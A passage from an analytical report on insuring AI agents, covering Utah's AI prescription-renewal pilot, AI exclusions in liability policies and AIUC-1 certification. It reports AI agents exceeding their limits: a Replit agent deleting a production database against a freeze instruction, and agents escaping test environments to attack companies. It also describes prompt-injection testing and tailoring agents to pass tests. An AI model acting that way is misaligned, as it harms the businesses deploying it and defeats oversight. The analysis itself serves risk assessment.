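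The AI office concedes that the full record is better, but argues that many people who renew prescriptions do not have it or do not study it. A Utah pharmacist is allowed to give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they have never met. In busy clinics, a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little attention to each. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that several of the usual ways of renewing prescriptions don't meet.

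The memorandum then explains where this comparison fails. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, but a text chat offers neither advantage. The pilot also treats long-term illness, where a patient's history matters most. The office admits that precise national data on how carefully clinics review renewals are limited, so the hurried clinic is a plausible but unmeasured benchmark.

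Hurried doctors lower this benchmark, as drunk drivers lower the average for driving, so an AI could match it and still practise medicine badly. A patient choosing between the AI and a careful doctor would want to know more than whether the AI matches the benchmark.

As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and write down the reason if they decline. It rejected a firm requirement partly because, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which the record matters most. That argument is shaky because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which a kidney test is relevant, according to the memorandum itself.

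Its other argument concerns people who run out of medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take medicines as prescribed. If faster renewals prevented some of those deaths, the AI could do more good than harm even if it made more mistakes than doctors. Malpractice premiums would reflect almost none of this benefit. A patient who has a stroke after her pills run out rarely has anyone to sue, so preventing that stroke would rarely save a malpractice insurer money.

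The memorandum also proposes rules for particular drugs. It would drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned surgery, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients on these drugs would also see a physician at about 90 days and have current lab results on file. These rules resemble conditions an insurer might attach to a policy. Doctronic's insurer may have imposed similar ones, but only the state's are public.

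### Terms that make the risk look small

While Doctronic was advertising its malpractice policy, its terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also said that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship, and they capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for nearly every patient.

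The state's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' legal remedies, but that only means Utah itself has not waived them. A private contract between the patient and the company might still waive them. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which first appeared in JAMA Health Forum, raised this problem in March. In May the AI office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause, stop denying that a doctor–patient relationship exists for renewals, and lift the cap for claims about renewals.

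Such terms would distort the price of insurance. Without the cap, the two $300,000 claims in the table above would cost the insurer $600,000, or $6 per renewal. If courts enforced the cap, those claims would cost $400 in damages, or less than half a cent per renewal, plus lawyers' fees. The same 40 patients would be injured in both cases, but some would not sue once they read the terms.

American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of this kind in medical care, so an insurer would not assume that the cap would always hold. But even if the insurer expected courts to enforce it in only half of cases, the expected loss would fall from $6 to about $3.

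Safer software and a tighter contract both reduce claims, but the contract is much cheaper. An insurer acting as a private regulator might therefore ask for tighter terms before it asked for better blood tests, so someone else has to make the AI and the doctor face the same liability. The state's later slides list "terms and conditions updates to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot, but don't quote the new terms.

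### Should an AI prescriber need a licence?

On April 20, 2026, soon after the launch, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only once it was running. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor must check for side effects and interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without that review, they said, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

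The state refused the call for immediate suspension the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. This was a good answer to that call, but it does not settle whether the agent should later work alone, which most of the critics fear.

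Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. The patient's regular doctor may not be able to catch the problem either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors about a renewal, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

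Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have income at stake, but that doesn't make the worry about blood thinners any less sound, and the state has since tightened the rules for those drugs and removed flecainide.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI prescribers to earn a licence as doctors do. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) compares the present with American medicine before 1910, when medical schools varied wildly. A survey of the schools then led to common standards. Bressman would have a central authority define what an AI must be able to do, test it before it treats patients, and monitor it afterwards. An exam like the one doctors sit would not be enough, because language models can pass it and still invent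 facts or tell people what they want to hear. Telling people what they want to hear is a danger in prescription renewals, because the patient usually wants approval.

Utah justifies the pilot by arguing that nobody can know how safely an AI renews prescriptions in ordinary use until one does so under supervision. Bressman replies that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could have supplied some by running its agent on old requests and comparing the results with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. This would not have replaced the pilot, but it would have been better initial evidence than 500 urgent-care visits.

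The two sides may be closer than the letters suggest. The state has begun an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the board. Its slides list a licence as one long-term possibility, with training that the federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate, a "digital residency" under state supervision, and continuing enforcement.

A licence would also help underwriters. It would define a class of AI prescriber, give courts a clearer standard of care, and create a disciplinary record that insurers could read years before claims came in. It could also require a minimum amount of cover and forbid terms like Doctronic's. It would be difficult to decide when a software update should require a new licence application.

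The jobs are also changing. In October 2026, Nolla Health said that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions, including for acne (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). An underwriter could learn little about the risk of initial prescriptions from a clean record on renewals, because when a drug is first prescribed, nobody has yet seen how the patient responds to it. In its slides, the state asks the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

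## Lawyers, consultants and other professionals: exclusions and human sign-off

Utah had to suspend some of its licensing rules before Doctronic's agent could renew prescriptions. Law firms and consultancies, by contrast, can usually let an AI agent research a case or draft a report without special permission, as long as a professional takes responsibility for the result. Their insurers therefore found that clients were already using agents under existing policies, and much of their response has been to change the policies' wording rather than the price.

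### How insurers price a professional firm

Insurers price professional liability cover mainly on a firm's fee income, headcount, type of work and past claims, though the mix varies by country. Frontier Economics' *Econometric analysis of professional indemnity insurance costs for legal service providers* (2023), a study for two legal regulators in England and Wales, reports that British underwriters normally base premiums on turnover. One interviewee said that American underwriters commonly use the number of fee earners, the staff whose work the firm bills to clients. Accountants' premiums depend on gross fees, according to ACCA's *Understanding gross fee requirements*. In Ontario, LAWPRO's *Lawyers in private practice, sole practitioners and lawyers in association or partnership* (2025) gives a base premium of C$3,250 per lawyer for 2026, which LAWPRO is raising to C$3,550 for 2027.

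The median law firm in Frontier's sample of about 280 paid 5% of its turnover for insurance. A firm that did 60% of its work in property paid a rate about 50% higher than one that did 30%, probably because property work produces the most claims, some of them many years later. Insurers said they also looked at each firm's own claims, but Frontier found no conclusive evidence that these affected the premium. Only 24% of the firms had had a claim paid in the previous two years, so underwriters and economists had little claims data to work with.

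Headcount and turnover are reasonable measures of human work because a lawyer can handle only so many matters a year. Twenty lawyers have roughly twice as many chances to miss a deadline as ten. AI agents don't have the same limit, so neither measure reliably tracks how much work they do.

Suppose a firm of 20 lawyers handles 4,000 matters a year at £500 each, for a turnover of £2 million. It pays a premium of £100,000, or £25 a matter, which is the right price for the human work. It then brings in AI agents, halves its staff and doubles its output. The last column shows how far claims per matter would have to fall for the new premium to be enough.

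| Premium charged on (invented rates) | Before | After | Fall in claims per matter needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, at £5,000 each | £100,000 | £50,000 | 75% |
| Turnover, at 5%, if fees per matter halve | £100,000 | £100,000 | 50% |
| Turnover, at 5%, if fees per matter stay the same | £100,000 | £200,000 | None |
| Matters, at £25 each | £100,000 | £200,000 | None |

Turnover is a better measure than headcount if the firm can keep its fees up, but clients who know that software did the drafting will probably ask for a discount.

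Actual premiums might respond even less than the third row suggests. In Frontier's results, larger firms pay a lower rate, and so do firms with fewer fee earners for their turnover. If both patterns held as simple power laws, doubling turnover would raise this firm's premium by about 43%, and having a quarter as many fee earners per pound of turnover would cancel nearly all of that. The firm would pay almost the same premium for twice the work. (This stretches the study well beyond the firms it covered.)

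Past claims also become less useful, because for some years they describe the staff who left. They can mislead an underwriter about the agent, too. An underwriter at LAWPRO (2026) wrote that 20 small claims for the same error might indicate bad habits that a lawyer "can't or won't change". But 20 identical errors by an agent might come from a single fault that its developer can fix in an afternoon. Under the Law Society of Alberta's *Enhanced Surcharge Protocol* (2019), a lawyer with 20 paid claims in five years would owe a surcharge of C$175,000 a year. If the insurer counted each of the agent's errors as a separate claim, the lawyer would keep paying long after the fix, and the agent's developer would pay no surcharge.

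### From silent cover to explicit wording

Until 2025, most liability policies did not mention AI. In July of that year, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers injuries, damaged property, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel. The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full.

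| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Professional, directors' and fiduciary liability | Claims from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI |

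According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, ISO's definition of generative AI includes any model trained on data that has "the ability to create content or responses". Any agent built on a language model therefore qualifies. If a builder's agent miscalculates a load and a ceiling falls on a visitor, CG 40 47 removes cover for the injury but CG 40 48 does not. If the agent libels a competitor in a brochure, both exclusions remove cover for the libel. Rosanes points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

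The ISO forms matter less to lawyers and consultants, whose mistakes mostly cost clients money rather than injure people. General liability insurance does not normally cover such losses, so these firms depend on professional liability insurance, and Berkley's exclusion would remove far more of that cover. It applies to the use of AI by "any person or entity", including a policyholder's failure to detect AI content made by someone else. A lawyer who never used AI could therefore lose cover for relying on a document that the other side had forged with it. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes another clause, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. In a 2026 survey, 69% of legal professionals said they used such tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, so this wording could remove cover for much of an ordinary law firm's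 work.

Instead of excluding AI, some insurers ask for a warranty, a promise that the policyholder makes in the policy. A firm might promise, for example, that a qualified person will read everything an agent writes before a client sees it. If the firm breaks the promise, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to using either explicit warranties or absolute exclusions.

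### Cyber policies and the missing attacker

Cyber insurance covers things like ransomware, stolen data and business lost while a company's systems are down. Most policies assume that a security event, such as a break-in, caused the loss. An AI agent can cause the same loss using access that the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security holes. The agent exploits one, moves through the systems and exposes sensitive data, with no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

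By August 2026, MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers were reviewing their policy wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked real companies. Most cyber insurers were clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for instance, said it would still pay when an AI event led to a conventional cyber incident. But some in the industry were discussing narrow exclusions, and some insurers may decide that an expensive decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber loss.

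A law firm could have both professional liability and cyber insurance and still not be covered for its AI agent's mistake. Suppose the agent, using access it was authorized to have, emails a client's merger plans to the wrong company. The professional liability insurer denies the claim under its AI exclusion, and the cyber insurer denies it because there was no attack. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* calls this "gap risk".

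### How many policies exclude AI?

In most American states an insurer must file a new clause with the regulator, so filings show which exclusions are available. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

These numbers count filings, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states will probably appear about 40 times, and "in force" means only that the insurer may attach the form to a policy. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case, and reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings in early 2026. But filings leave out insurers in the non-admitted market, where Rosanes expects exclusions to be more widespread.

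Nobody seems to have published how many policies contain an exclusion. In a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management (2026) republished in July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith had earlier predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but his company, Testudo, sells separate AI cover and would gain customers if they did. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company also has a commercial interest, because it sells evidence that helps underwriters price AI.

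AI exclusions still seem uncommon in lawyers' policies. Sean Burke, a broker at Jencap, said in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* that the vast majority of law firms' professional liability policies have no express AI exclusion. This seems to conflict with the Willis research, unless Willis was describing the wording insurers now offer across all professions and Burke was describing the policies law firms hold.

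Lawyers are profitable to insure, so an insurer that excluded AI from its policies could lose good clients to one that did not. Risk & Insurance's *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Post Strong Results Despite Rising Social Inflation Pressures* (2026) reports an operating ratio of 58.7 for specialist insurers of lawyers in 2024, compared with 84.7 for commercial casualty insurance generally. A lower ratio means higher profitability. In England and Wales, the solicitors' regulator sets minimum terms for every policy, which leaves insurers little room to add an exclusion.

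### Human review as a condition of cover

Burke expects law firms' existing policies to pay for AI mistakes "where human oversight, review and protocols are in place". He is less confident about a firm that, without adequate checks, files a brief citing six cases that do not exist. An insurer might argue that this was no legal service at all, rather than a careless one, and so the policy did not cover it. If courts accepted that argument, whether a firm had any cover would depend on human review, even if its policy did not mention AI.

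Such a requirement can affect a firm more than its premium does. If the firm in the earlier example had a lawyer spend half an hour checking each of its 8,000 matters, at £60 an hour, it would pay £30 a matter for review, compared with £25 for insurance. The checks would also take 4,000 hours a year, over a quarter of the working time of ten lawyers at 1,500 hours each, which would limit how much work the firm could hand to agents.

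In a competitive market, the price of insurance would fall as the agent improved, but a requirement to review everything would stay the same. Suppose review costs £30 a matter, the agent makes a costly mistake in 1 matter in 100, and reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes. The firm then spends £3,750 on review for each mistake it prevents. If the agent improves to 1 costly mistake in 1,000 matters, and reviewers catch only 40% because they so rarely see one, preventing a mistake costs £75,000. If a typical mistake costs £20,000, full review is no longer worth the money. Utah's agreement with Doctronic partly allows for this, since doctors check a smaller share of prescription renewals as the pilot goes on.

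Insurers do not yet enforce review very closely. Burke calls their questions about AI "largely a check-the-box inquiry", though he predicts that within 12 to 18 months firms without written protocols will no longer get the best terms.

### Does the reviewer catch the mistakes?

Fabricated citations are the best-known test of human sign-off, which has not reliably stopped them. In September 2025 a California court fined an attorney $10,000 for an appeal that contained 21 fake quotations from ChatGPT. American lawyers must sign what they file in court, but this requirement did not stop that attorney or others whom courts have sanctioned for similar fabrications. Consultants have made the same mistake. According to National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a refund for an AI-generated report with fabricated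 quotes and academic references.

These cases show that a signature does not guarantee that anyone has read the document. They cannot show how often lawyers miss fake citations when they do check, because nobody counts the ones they catch and delete before filing.

They are also weak evidence of insured losses. A court fine punishes the lawyer, whereas a malpractice claim compensates a client, who usually has to show that competent work would have produced a better result. If the appeal was hopeless anyway, the fake quotations may have cost the client very little.

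Law firms' insurers seem to be starting to receive AI-related claims. EPIC, an insurance broker, surveyed 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the largest American law firms. Seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who runs the survey, said in Snape (2026), *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, that in earlier years underwriters had worried about AI but had not seen claims. The published results do not give the number or cost of AI claims, so a reported increase could be a rise from one claim to three. The results also do not separate work that a lawyer had checked from work that nobody had checked. Conflicts of interest, which have little to do with AI, remained the largest cause of claims.

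There seems to be no published comparison of insurance claims with and without human review. Human review probably reduces losses most where a check is quick and has a definite answer, such as whether a cited case exists, but software can do that check just as well and more cheaply. Where the question is whether a contract clause suits the client, a reviewer may have to redo much of the work to find a mistake, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to approve the draft without doing so.

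A human reviewer is useful to an insurer even if they catch no mistakes. Once a lawyer has signed off on an agent's work, the insurer can treat a mistake as the lawyer's negligence, which has an established standard of care, a rating class and decades of claims history. "The duty of competence cannot be outsourced to an algorithm," Garczynski said. That is sound law, but it determines who is responsible for a mistake and doesn't make mistakes less likely. An insurer could test whether reviewers reduce losses by planting known errors in a sample of an agent's drafts and counting how many the firm's lawyers find.

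### Who answers when nobody signs

A business can be liable for what an AI system tells customers even if no employee has approved it. Rosanes lists *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) among the early tests of liability for AI. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

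Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But there seems to be little reason to hold a company less responsible for an agent that issued refunds itself. A consultancy that let an agent advise clients unsupervised would probably not be protected by the lack of a human signature. A signature mainly adds a second person to hold responsible, who may also face professional discipline.

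Exclusions therefore matter most to the deployer. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for claims over promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". An airline can easily pay C$812 itself, but if its chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers, at about C$650 each before interest and fees, it would owe about C$6.5 million without insurance.

### The case for excluding AI, and the reply

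Lam argues that exclusions keep insurance available. Underwriters who cannot judge a firm's AI risk "might just walk away" from the firm, but an exclusion lets them keep covering the rest of its work. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI*, adds that insurers have little loss history to work from and that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims.

Another reason is that the people who drafted the old wording never decided whether an agent's mistake counted as a professional service. A firm with silent cover may therefore learn whether its insurer will pay only after a loss, and perhaps a lawsuit. A clear exclusion would at least tell the firm in advance, but the new exclusions are not always clear. State regulators have rejected some because the language was too broad or the definition of generative AI was missing or inadequate, though they had rejected fewer than 1% of the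 filings by April 2026.

The main objection to a blanket exclusion is that it treats safe and unsafe uses of AI alike. The ISO forms, as their publisher describes them, make no exception for an agent that has passed tests or for work that a person has checked. An engineer who checks every AI calculation by hand loses the same cover as one who forwards the results unread. The exclusion may discourage both from using AI, even for work where it would make fewer mistakes than their staff.

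An exclusion also rules out comparing agents with people. The law firm Lander & Rogers, quoted in *Silent alarm* (2026), warns that insurers may use exclusions to refuse claims they can trace to "autonomous system outputs rather than employee actions". A policy would then cover a deadline missed by a paralegal but not one missed by an agent, even if agents missed half as many deadlines as paralegals.

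The lack of data is a fair reason to be careful in 2026, but exclusions help to prolong it. An insurer that never pays for AI mistakes doesn't build the claims record it needs to price them, so a partial exclusion seems better than an absolute one. Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can audit. The firm would then have to show what its agent did and who checked it. Insurers offering affirmative cover for AI agents need the same kind of evidence to set a price.

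## AIUC-1 and task logs: pricing an agent that has no claims history

Affirmative cover, a policy that explicitly covers AI losses, is hard to price because most AI agents have no claims history. An insurer can instead test the agent or study logs of its earlier tasks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) maintains AIUC-1, a standard for testing agents, and arranges insurance for those that pass. In 2026 researchers in Hong Kong and Hangzhou proposed pricing each task from the agent's log, a method they call trace-economic underwriting.

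### Why past claims are a poor guide

To price from past claims, an actuary needs similar units, a count of those units, claims that have mostly closed, and a risk that has stayed about the same since. Car insurance comes close to meeting these four conditions, but AI agents meet none of them.

The same model might summarise documents for a law firm and execute trades for a brokerage. As Trout and colleagues point out, these jobs carry very different risks even if the safeguards are identical, so an average over both is wrong for each. Counting the tasks is also difficult, because the company that runs the model often has the best records of use. Use can jump when a business moves from a pilot to full production, so a count from the start of a policy soon goes out of date.

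Claims data arrives slowly and is incomplete, because companies settle many lawsuits in private and an agent can seem to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers that people notice late or never.

The risk also changes as agents improve. In mid-2026, the length of task that agents could complete alone was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and claims from the start of the year would come from a weaker agent doing easier jobs.

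From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Over a similar period, the worst incidents went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. If the average cost of an incident had risen fivefold, the expected loss per use would not have changed. Insurers should not use the 80% figure to set premiums, because AIUC itself says the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

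### Pooling reports of what went wrong

A shared record of incidents could help insurers before they have many claims of their own. Volunteers and academics already collect public reports, such as one about a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. But public databases rarely give the cost of an incident in dollars, and they leave out the number of tasks that went well, which an insurer needs to calculate how often incidents happen.

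Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a common database from public reports and their policyholders' private records. Each entry would give the model and version, how the business had deployed it, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the cause and, where possible, the log. A federal law shields American insurers from antitrust rules when they pool claims data. They hold back mainly because each hopes its own data will give it an advantage in pricing. Trout and colleagues think this advantage will not last long for AI, since the data become outdated within months.

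Companies have reasons to keep quiet about near misses, and insurers have sometimes helped them hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. The paper therefore recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents. For lesser ones, it suggests a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of severe incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that data will go only to regulators.

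Anonymous reports would improve estimates of the average risk, but an insurer couldn't use them to rate a particular firm. If the reports named the firm and each near miss raised its premium, the firm would soon stop reporting near misses. A legal duty to disclose works better for severe incidents, which are harder to hide.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certification has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. For example, the control on hallucinations (plausible statements that a model makes up) requires filters that check answers against source material, citations that users can see, and an evaluation that the agent must pass.

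Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations, while NIST's framework recommends safeguards against them without requiring any. Of the four, only AIUC-1 sets scores that an agent must reach, which they liken to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking whether it has brakes.

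Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, after which the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, puts the number of scenarios at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Some involve prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page are meant to make the agent misuse its access. Human testers also attempt multi-step attacks. A certificate lasts 12 months, during which the agent must pass new technical tests every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter and added controls for voice agents in January 2026.

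Accounts differ on who runs the tests. Zeltser writes that AIUC does the technical testing while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. That fits BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which describes BSI's role as an audit of operational controls. But Mindgard says the auditor performs and validates the testing. If Zeltser is right, the testing is independent of the company seeking a certificate but not of AIUC.

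AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so that company also decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A certificate for an agent that answers questions about refunds provides little evidence about the same agent once it can pay refunds.

### Who has the insurance, and on what terms

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to earn the AIUC-1 certificate and to buy a policy backed by it. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. AiNews reports ElevenLabs' claim that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements. Cisco, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase gave technical advice on the standard, which does not mean that their agents are certified. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes a rival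 standard, considers AIUC-1 a strong fit for regulated industries such as healthcare and finance.

AIUC does not appear to have published the ElevenLabs policy's premium, limit or exclusions. Certification has no list price, and Mindgard found no public rule for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. An insurer can write a policy that lets it refuse a claim if the certificate has lapsed, so a deployer would want to know in advance whether it would still be covered after a failed test.

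Other insurers sell affirmative cover as an addition to an existing policy, such as cyber insurance, or as a separate AI policy. The additions often have a lower limit for AI losses. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million for the separate policies, which may cover hallucinations, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. They describe these products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. Some insurers also sell performance guarantees, which work like a warranty on the AI system. Trout and colleagues expect these guarantees to become a smaller part of the market.

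They also suggest that insurers exclude losses that start in the underlying model, to avoid paying thousands of claims at once. That would make AI policies narrower still, because the exclusion would cover hallucinations, the best-known way for AI to fail. Suppose an airline's agent invents a discount. The policy would pay if the airline had set the agent up badly, but not if the model had made up the discount by itself. To find out which happened, a claims adjuster might run the same prompt on the bare model. But if the model makes that mistake once in 50 tries, one correct answer would be weak evidence that the model wasn't at fault.

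### The company that certifies also sells the policy

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. The security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC itself money.

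How much AIUC would lose by certifying a bad agent depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC reportedly designs and prices policies for a commission, while a licensed insurer pays the claims, and Beazley has been named as one such partner. Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy costs $200,000 a year and AIUC earns a $30,000 commission, plus a $10,000 bonus if claims stay low. If AIUC refuses to certify the agent, it loses the $30,000. If it certifies a bad agent that causes a $5 million loss, it forfeits the $10,000 bonus and its partner pays the $5 million.

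That sum exaggerates the temptation, because a partner that lost $5 million might stop working with AIUC, and AIUC would then lose its commission on every policy. The founders' reply is reasonable if AIUC has a large insurance business to protect, but weaker while the company is young and needs customers.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would be better than letting AI developers pick their own auditors, because insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. In AIUC's case, most of that capital belongs to its partner, so the partner should retest a sample of certified agents itself and preferably publish how often they lead to claims.

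Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Insurers based airbag discounts on years of crash and injury data, and there is no comparable data for AIUC-1 yet.

### Evaluations in place of claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, argues that tests can stand in for claims data until there is enough of it. Its plan for AI insurance also includes shared incident data, disaster models, standards, clearer policies and continuous monitoring. Trout and colleagues think these measures together could let a single large company buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030.

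They propose using evaluations that imitate an agent's normal work to estimate how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the agent, would indicate how bad a failure could get. Insurers could often estimate the cost of a failure from past claims against people, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so.

Their schematic formula is:

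premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A hypothetical agent handles a million tasks a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, so its expected annual loss is $200,000. Good safeguards might multiply that by 0.8, a risky sector by 1.5, and the risk of many agents failing together by 1.2, giving $288,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $320,000. Because the formula multiplies its factors, errors compound. If all six factors were 30% too high, the premium would be nearly five times what it should be.

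Much of this plan would benefit AIUC, which sells both evaluations and insurance. According to a footnote, three of the authors work there, although the author list shows four. Other authors work for insurers and brokers that could sell the cover, including QBE, Generali and Aon. One author works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. Sanmi Koyejo, the second author, is at Stanford, whose trustworthy AI lab helped develop AIUC-1.

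The paper lists AIUC-1's drawbacks, calling it rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". It also asks insurers to give up private data, which a sales pitch would be unlikely to do. Its commercial ties are still a reason to check its most important assertions, above all that test results can replace claims data.

### Do test scores predict claims?

There seems to be no published comparison of AIUC-1 scores with insurance claims. Passing many tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If an agent passed all 5,000 scenarios, and they were a random sample of its real work, its failure rate would probably be below 0.06%, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. At a rate of 0.06%, an agent that handled a million tasks a year would still fail about 600 times.

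The scenarios are not a random sample, though. Mindgard notes that the 5,000 include many variants of the same attacks. If they amounted to only 50 distinct tests, a run with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Most customers don't attack the agent, so its failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than in testing. But an agent that resists every attack could still misread an ordinary request.

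An insurer would need years to check the scores against its own claims. Suppose agents with low scores result in a claim in 4% of policy-years, and agents with high scores in 2%. With equal numbers of each, the insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years, with about 70 claims, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 policies, that would take more than four years, and AIUC would revise its standard about 18 times in that period.

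Companies can also tailor their agents to the test. Mindgard advises them to test continuously so that they "fail privately" before the quarterly exam. This is good engineering if they fix the underlying weakness, but much less useful if they only block the known examples. Suppose an agent resists 90% of attacks, and its developer then adds filters for the published ones. The agent might now resist 99% of published attacks but only 91% of new ones. An underwriter who relied on the exam score would assume a 1% failure rate, when the rate against new attacks was 9%. AIUC's quarterly additions and human testers should reduce this problem. Keeping some scenarios secret, and pricing only on those, would reduce it further.

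AIUC-1's pass marks also don't show how an agent compares with the people it might replace. An insurer could make that comparison by giving employees and the agent the same few hundred refund requests, some of them fraudulent, and adding up what each wrongly paid out.

### Pricing a task from its log

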